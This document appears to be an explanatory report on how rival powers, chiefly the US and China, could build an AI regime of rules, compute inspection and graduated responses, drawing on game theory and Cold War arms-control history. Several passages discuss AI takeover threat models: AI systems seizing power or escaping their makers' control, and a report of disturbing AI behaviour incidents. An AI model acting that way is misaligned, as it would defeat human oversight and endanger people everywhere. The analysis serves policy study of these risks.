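# Designing a Cooperative AI Regime Between Rival Powers: Rules, Inspection and Graduated Responses

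## What is a cooperative AI regime between rival powers?

A cooperative AI regime is a standing arrangement of rules, inspection and agreed responses between states that remain rivals. Its limited purpose is to let each state keep competing in AI without fearing that the other's most advanced projects will endanger its survival. The states that matter most are the United States and China, which lead the field. No such regime exists, although Washington and Beijing have begun official talks on AI. There are proposals, most of them from 2025 and 2026, and a much older record of enemies jointly limiting their weapons. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies that definition to AI.

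Each party to a cooperative AI regime assumes that the other may be cheating, unlike allies, who share secrets because they expect to fight on the same side.

The difference between a cooperative regime and a treaty that bans a technology is less sharp. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty for the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training AI models above a fixed size and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It also includes inspectors and penalties, and a regime can include a ban as one of its rules. But a regime need not stop the technology. It can rest on "rules of the road", which are agreed rules about what each side will do, avoid and announce while they continue to compete.

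Deterrence alone needs no agreement. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, describes deterrence as attaching penalties to an action to make it less attractive. A state can do this alone by naming a redline, a development or act that it says it will answer with serious measures, and committing itself to that response. A regime adds the other side's consent to the rules, a way to check compliance, and an assurance, alongside the threat, that a state that complies will not be harmed. The assurance matters because a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply.

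### What rivals fear

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that does most intellectual work about as well as capable people. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and forecasts of when someone might build one vary widely.

Strategists worry most about one route to it, intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, so that each generation builds the next. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in a podcast interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025) that a company with about 200 human researchers could, once it had an AI that did research well, run 100,000 copies of it at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months might then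 become impossible for rivals to close. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this full autonomy from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. The boundary may be hard to see from outside a laboratory, or even from inside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of recursion are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers.

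Imagine two rivals, State A and State B, and suppose that State A starts a recursion. State B has two things to fear.

State A may succeed and keep control of the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage that could follow. With "subnuclear dominance", State A could subdue its rivals even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example by using a cyberweapon to wreck a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise those deterrents. AI might reveal where State B's submarines and mobile missile launchers are, or make possible a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

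State A may also lose control of its own system. The damage from an AI with unintended aims would not be limited to the country that built it, so State B would suffer from a failure it had no part in. The likelihood of this is contested. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

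Some experts think the military fear is overblown. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He may be right, but the fear can do harm even if it is mistaken, because a state that expects a disarming strike will be quick to use its weapons in a crisis. States have also considered preventive action against a rival's weapons programme before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

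### Compute, and who holds it

Any plan to manage these fears relies on the fact that advanced AI takes a great deal of computing. Compute is the computing work used to train or run AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference can use the same chips.

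Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would forbid repeating even that run. A single AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than 300 years to train DeepSeek-R1. Ten thousand such chips working together would need under twelve days. Because the chips must exchange results constantly, developers prefer to put them in the same place.

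A cooperative AI regime would focus on large data centres, which cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, a state could not easily hide them underground. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the hardware cost of the leading systems has doubled roughly every year, and few governments have kept up with that spending. The same study found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the total, compared with 15% for China.

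Ownership is also concentrated within the private sector. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Owners and users differ because cloud companies rent out chips, so Epoch separately tracks how much compute five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

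Inspectors therefore have something large and countable to look for. A government that signs an agreement is also promising how its companies will behave, so it must be able to see what those companies are doing and restrain them before it can reassure anyone else.

Training runs may not stay as large or as visible as they are now. Scher and colleagues stress that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP each year, so a compute ceiling that is safe now may become unsafe. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), says that states can watch each other's projects only while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, which could change.

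### Rules, inspection and graduated responses

The regime has three parts: agreed rules about which developments count as threatening, inspection of each side's computing power and AI capabilities, and a known sequence of responses when one side seems to have broken a rule.

Inspection is part of verification, the process by which one side becomes confident that the other is keeping the rules. Satellite images, spying and whistleblower reports can also contribute. One task for inspectors is counting chips. A harder one is capability inspection, which means checking what a rival's AI systems can do. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that one side finds suspicious.

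Responses to a violation form an escalation ladder, ordered from mild to severe, with a formal question near the bottom and perhaps sabotage near the top. A graduated response starts low on the ladder and moves up only if the violation continues or the evidence grows.

In the earlier example, State A and State B have agreed that neither will start an intelligence recursion and that each will announce its largest training runs. Then State B's satellites detect an unannounced data centre in State A that draws as much power as a city.

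Suppose first that the two states have rules and graduated responses but no inspection. State B cannot tell from the air whether State A is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI. It must either punish State A on a guess or wait and hope that State A is complying. If State A is innocent, it has no way to prove it.

Now suppose the two states have inspection but no agreed responses. Inspectors enter the building and find a recursion under way, but State B has no settled way to act on the finding. State A may conclude that nothing will happen and carry on, while State B's leaders, improvising under pressure, may go straight to an attack that State A did not expect.

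If a regime has inspection and responses but no rules, the two states have no agreed standard for judging what inspectors find, even when the inspectors report it accurately. State A might call its work ordinary commercial research, while State B considers it a bid for dominance and begins to retaliate. To State A, that retaliation looks like unprovoked aggression.

When all the parts are in place, State B can ask for a challenge inspection and State A has a reason to grant it. If inspectors find that the data centre serves customers, the matter ends. If State A refuses the inspection, the refusal is a breach, and State B takes the next step on the ladder while repeating its assurance that it will step back down once State A complies.

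All of this takes time, and the time available depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability after it stops complying. If a state can reach that capability in three months but inspectors need four to confirm the violation, the regime fails however well its rules are drafted. In Gan's illustrative economic model, which uses assumed inputs, a follower that starts six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start of the pause. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because the stock of chips keeps growing while the frontier stands still.

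Published plans combine the parts in different ways. Gan analyses "Plan A", a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the US and China agree in 2029 not to race for superintelligence. They halt frontier AI development in 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

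### From Cold War arms control to MAIM

The parts of such a regime are older than AI. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on strategic weapons and argued at length over how to verify them. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks pointed to the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The states gave up some secrecy because mutual ignorance was the greater danger.

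In March 2025 Hendrycks applied this tradition to superintelligence in a paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper's wider strategy also covers keeping AI chips away from terrorists and strengthening a state's own economy and armed forces. Its distinctive step in dealing with rivals was to combine threats of sabotage with escalation ladders, transparency and verification.

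The paper calls the resulting form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each superpower watches the other's leading AI projects and threatens to sabotage any bid for sole possession of superintelligence. If the threat fails, it carries out the sabotage. The means range from covert operations that spoil a training run, through cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant, to physical strikes. The acronym alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. MAD relies on retaliation, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that the superpowers are already in roughly this position because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. To keep it stable, they recommend making the escalation ladder known in advance, building data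 centres far from cities and opening them to some outside scrutiny.

Critics dispute whether such threats would deter anyone, and the wider debate is about where a regime should begin. The deterrence-first school, which includes Hendrycks and Khoja, expects states to accept inspection only under credible threats, which then serve as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. The verified-agreement-first school, which includes Scher and colleagues, wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate a halt and check it by tracking chips, with disruption of forbidden projects as a fallback. A third school, to which Rendall and colleagues are close, favours mutual restraint without threats of attack. It judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and asks the United States to put safety ahead of speed, both alone and together with China. Opponents of international limits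 would rather win the race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took a similar view in 2024, when it advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

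## Why would rivals accept limits that either could break?

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. Each will accept limits only if keeping them serves its own interests, and only while it believes the other is keeping them too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out how strong that belief has to be.

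### The race as a game

State A and State B can each choose between restraint, which here means keeping an agreement not to race for superintelligence, and racing. Suppose State A values the four possible outcomes as follows, and State B's values mirror State A's.

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **State A races** | 3 | 2 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real government. In this version, State A prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. Racing alone is slightly worse, because even a winner might provoke a war or lose control of its own system. Its worst outcome is holding back while State B races.

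Let p be the probability State A assigns to State B restraining itself. On average, restraint is then worth 4p to State A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. So State A should keep the agreement if it is at least two-thirds sure that State B will keep it too, and race otherwise.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is stable because neither state gains by breaking it alone. Unfortunately, mutual racing is also stable, because neither state gains by stopping alone.

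Now suppose State A values racing alone at 5, perhaps because it expects superintelligence to let it dominate State B at little risk. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. State A will race even if it is certain that State B will not. If State B reasons the same way, each gets 2 when it could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which a promise alone cannot solve.

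Inspection might deter cheating. Suppose inspectors catch cheating in time with probability d, and both states then return to open racing, worth 2 to each. Cheating on a restrained rival is then worth 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. Once d reaches 1/3, cheating is worth no more than the 4 that State A would get by complying. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still remove the temptation to cheat on a partner who is sure to comply.

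Few states are that sure of a rival, so State A must also allow for State B cheating. Inspection helps here too, because catching State B in time raises State A's result from 0 to 2. With both effects included, State A should restrain itself if p is at least (2 − 2d)/(1 + d). Better inspection therefore reduces how much the two states need to trust each other. When d is 1/3, the threshold is 1, so State A would have to be certain of State B. The threshold falls to two-thirds when d is 1/2 and to about 22% when d is 4/5.

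The share of cheating that inspectors must catch also depends on the stakes and on what happens to a side caught cheating. If racing alone were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch three-quarters of cheating attempts. If a side caught cheating kept a head start worth 3, they would have to catch half. If the agreed penalties instead left it with 0, catching one in five would be enough. The chance of detection, d, depends on breakout time as well as on the inspectors' skill.

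A trust dilemma can also end in a race that neither side wanted. Suppose there is no inspection, and State A holds the trust-dilemma values in the table but thinks there is a 40% chance that State B values racing alone at 5. A state with those values always races, so State A can put the chance that State B will hold back at 60% at most. That is below two-thirds, so State A races. State B may have the same values and doubts as State A, and race too.

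### The argument that racing defeats itself

The game the United States and China are in depends largely on what a state can expect to gain from racing alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it can expect very little. For the sake of argument, they accept the premises of those who want the United States to race: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. They then argue that, if these premises hold, a state that races would face three barriers.

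One barrier to winning the race is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, perhaps in a limited strike that it hopes will not bring nuclear retaliation. The racer would be safe if its rivals had not grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but that would be hard with one so large. Its rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Rivals that can steal the leader's work by spying will keep up, and those that cannot will have more reason to attack.

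Another risk is loss of control. A system able to overpower other countries' armed forces could overpower its maker's too. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals would match or disrupt a gradual one. Sudden progress leaves engineers the least time to learn how to control what they have built.

The last barrier is domestic. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup far easier. An American victory could therefore destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

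Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their payoff table fits this conclusion only if the first number in each pair is the column player's. Then mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint while the rival races 0. With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspection could be far from perfect and still suffice, and that states might hardly need to enforce a treaty.

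Katzke and Futerman's argument relies heavily on values that governments may not share. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and their argument persuades only leaders who already see the dangers as they do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same kind of game in steps. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect its risks. These include AI systems seizing power, people misusing systems that work as intended, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical work on making AI do what its designers intend directly addresses only the first of these risks, and racing leaves less time for that work. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would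 have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it.

They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, level with mutual restraint, because coming first may not bring dominance. The leader might need an AI many steps ahead of its rivals, rather than one, to gain a decisive edge. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could bring further benefits, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war.

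| Payoffs | Both restrained | Racing alone | Both racing | Restrained alone | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma, as above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, as above | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, start | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| The same, after doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
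| The same, final version | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Neither paper calculates the last column, which follows arithmetically from the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much. That order changes decisively in the final step, when they add the benefits of cooperation. Two states that stopped racing but did not otherwise cooperate would stay at the tie, so the argument partly assumes the cooperation it recommends.

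### The case for racing

A government could accept all of this arithmetic and still race, because it disagrees about the inputs.

A state that is well ahead might expect to finish before its rival can copy the work or organise an attack, especially if intelligence recursion turns a small lead into a large one. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that an attack on American data centres would risk American nuclear retaliation, and a confident leader could count on that risk to deter its rivals. A government that thinks this way values racing alone at about 5 and sees little reason to give that up for a stalemate.

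A rival may doubt the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a fair account of the arguments against slowing AI development. Safety researchers may learn most from the most capable systems, which could eventually do much of the research themselves, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. Delay would also postpone the benefits of advanced AI, which could cure diseases and speed up economic growth.

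Even a government that takes the danger seriously may race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they regard as equally disastrous. Racing is then the safer choice for them, although it risks human extinction. Inspection is supposed to change that choice by bringing the 20% below 10%.

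A state may also think that its rival will cheat regardless. In that case p is close to zero, and racing is the better choice even in a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that races on this assumption may make it come true. In 2025, they saw no real race to AGI under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between the leading countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models for anyone to download.

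The news since then is less encouraging. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, October 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents of disturbing AI behavior. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing appeared willing to follow. A suspicious rival may mistake unwillingness to slow down for a race to superintelligence.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) also oppose the race, but *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter". Two countries that scrap missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, whereas giving up frontier AI also means losing its medical and economic benefits. In the game, this loss lowers the value of mutual restraint. If that value fell from 4 to 2.5 while the value of racing alone stayed at 3, the trust dilemma would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Goldstein and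 Salib would rather have the two countries build the world's best AI laboratory together and share its models, so that neither falls behind.

Rivals might also accept limits if they were narrower. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could cover superintelligence projects and leave ordinary AI alone, because the two would be easy to tell apart. Their claim was more plausible in 2024. If recursive self-improvement is already beginning in the coding work of commercial AI developers, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, a superintelligence project may develop within work the treaty permits.

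### Can either side count on its lead?

Much of the case for racing depends on how far apart the rivals are. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 in the spring of 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months.

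News coverage over the same period made it easy to conclude that the gap had closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap shrank to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In July, after the Beijing company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased". By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

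These figures conflict less than they appear to. A few percentage points on a test can represent many months of work, particularly when the best models are close to full marks. A model can also lead in one field while trailing overall. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 topped a world ranking for coding by AI agents, yet CAISI (2026) found its overall capabilities behind the American frontier. Then, in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Part of the change came from new American models, and part from Artificial Analysis revising its tests.

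Estimates of the American lead in months depend on how models are compared, because developers release models at intervals and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a Chinese model with the next American model up gives one answer, comparing it with the next one down gives another, and fitting smooth curves to both countries' results gives a third. Release dates may also hide part of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese companies do.

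A lead of six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2026. That is small given that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk attributes much of the narrowness of the lead to Chinese developers training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and using methods and data that American companies paid to develop. It estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. The evidence for that figure is thin, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* doubts that distillation is the main explanation. American companies have begun to block distillation, and Tom's Hardware reports that this, together with tighter controls on renting chips abroad, could widen the gap to nine months.

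A nine-month lead would probably not be safe if progress stays gradual, because the follower would soon have what the leader has now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. If recursion makes progress explosive, nine months might be decisive. But China would know that too and would have those months to sabotage the project, while the United States would be trying to control a system that was changing faster than anyone could study it. China, with a sixteenth of the compute, has even less reason to expect victory, although it has stayed within reach so far. On this evidence, neither government has good reason to value a solo race at 5.

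Governments act on their own reading of the evidence, however, and the same lead can support opposite policies. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, took a harder line, saying that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, a larger one will not make the United States more willing to accept limits.

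ChinaTalk argues that the United States has more room to slow down than it thinks, because Chinese developers who follow closely behind American ones would also slow somewhat. If so, holding back while China races is still the worst outcome for the United States, but a less damaging one. Raising that outcome's payoff from 0 to 1 in the original trust dilemma lowers the confidence the United States needs in Chinese restraint from two-thirds to one-half.

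China has no such lead to protect it. If it broke an agreement while seven months behind, it would have to catch up before it could pull ahead, which would give the United States some time to notice and respond. If the United States broke the agreement, China would fall further behind from the first day. Inspectors who needed three months to confirm a violation might therefore be fast enough for Washington but too slow to reassure Beijing.

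## When have enemies agreed to be inspected, and did it work?

Inspectors find violations faster when the inspected state lets them see more. States have usually let rivals see very little. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to on-site inspections under an arms control treaty in 1987, more than four decades after the first atomic bombs.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though they could keep the same balance of power for less money. They find the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect it.

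They answer that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to show compliance without exposing the inspected state to attack.

Suppose State A inspects State B, which is tempted to arm in secret. In each period, trying to arm costs State B an amount k and succeeds with probability q. Success is worth G more to State B than being caught and punished. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, inspectors detect it with probability d. By avoiding an arms race or a war, the agreement saves the two states a total of S, and State A can offer State B up to that amount as a reward for complying. State B loses the reward if inspectors catch it, or if it succeeds and its new weapons come to light. Leaving aside the lower value of future payoffs, State A can offer an agreement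 that State B would keep if

(q + d(1 − q))S ≥ qG − k.

With the illustrative values q = 0.1, k = 1, G = 100 and S = 20, inspectors must have at least a 39% chance of detecting an unfinished attempt in each period. If faster technology makes State B twice as likely to succeed in each period and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to 94%, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

The detection rate also has a maximum, because the more State A's inspectors learn, the better State A's chances in a war, and at some point it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. If that point comes when inspectors can detect 60% of attempts, the two states can settle on any detection rate from 39% to 60% in the slower case and on none in the faster one. If inspectors learned only whether State B was complying, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could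 then always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their most striking example. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. He feared that inspections would expose how he was protected while the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. His fear had some basis, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

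States found it easier to agree on arms limits when they could check on each other without inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. The same powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

### Telling a weapon from its civilian counterpart

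Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has a civilian use, so having one cannot by itself explain the difference.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how much its military and civilian development overlap, how each side deploys it, and how fast each side can convert civilian equipment into weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

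Their other variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors will learn about other things while examining it. High integration therefore makes inspection riskier for the inspected state, even when low distinguishability makes it more necessary.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
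| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements that need close inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

A technology's place in this table can change over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the Soviet Union kept its long-range missiles in hardened silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides limited their missiles. Civilian and military spacecraft, however, became harder to tell apart. As spacecraft became able to dock with one another, a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons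 failed.

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, five of which spent at least part of their history in the dead zone. Only biotechnology produced an agreement there, and it was weak. Five cases are too few to prove that agreement in the dead zone is impossible, and scoring each technology relies on judgement.

### The INF Treaty

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet SS-20s travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count them.

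In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would give Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth and radar technology. The talks progressed when the Americans designed narrower inspections and Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits that pattern.

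Under the INF Treaty, each side first declared its missiles and sites, and inspectors checked the declarations. American teams made 114 of these baseline inspections in 60 days, according to an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie recalls leading the first American team to do so, and says several inspectors sheltered from a rainstorm inside the missile's canister.

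After that, the INF Treaty let each side inspect declared or formerly declared sites at short notice. The limit was 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each country also had up to 30 inspectors living outside a missile plant in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where they checked vehicles leaving the plant. The two governments took disputes to a joint commission, which could also agree on new procedures and equipment, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

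The negotiators protected secrets by limiting what inspectors could measure. A sensor at the factory gate showed whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that used the neutrons each missile gave off to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

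By May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all 2,692 missiles declared under the INF Treaty. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts 749 American inspections and 554 Soviet or Russian ones by June 1994. The inspections continued after the Soviet Union broke up.

American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, because INF inspectors had no general right to search undeclared sites. Several European countries also destroyed similar missiles of their own without INF inspectors checking, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records.

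The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, because neither side wanted the other's officers around its bases indefinitely. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* reports that the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019. Continuing the inspections might not have helped, because Russia could have developed a new missile away from the declared sites.

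The six-year delay suggests a weakness in Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that State A punishes any cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If State B expects the same reluctance, better inspection will do less to deter it from cheating.

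### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, assigns inspections to an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Coe and Vaynman think a third party can ease the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state is complying. But both sides must trust the third party to be impartial and to keep spies out.

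Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely visit declared weapons sites and chemical plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

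The accused state can still protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter. It also has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

No member had used this right by the end of 2025. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, it has helped to clear the state it suspects. It also invites a challenge in return. These explanations are plausible but hard to test without any cases.

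Syria had the kind of hidden programme that challenge inspections were supposed to uncover. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Other members relied on investigations after the attacks instead of demanding a challenge inspection. A right to demand inspections under an AI agreement could also go unused unless the two governments treated requests as routine, perhaps by giving each side a fixed number a year, as the INF Treaty did.

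### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed diseases such as plague and smallpox as weapons.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but could not prove it, and they learned its size only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

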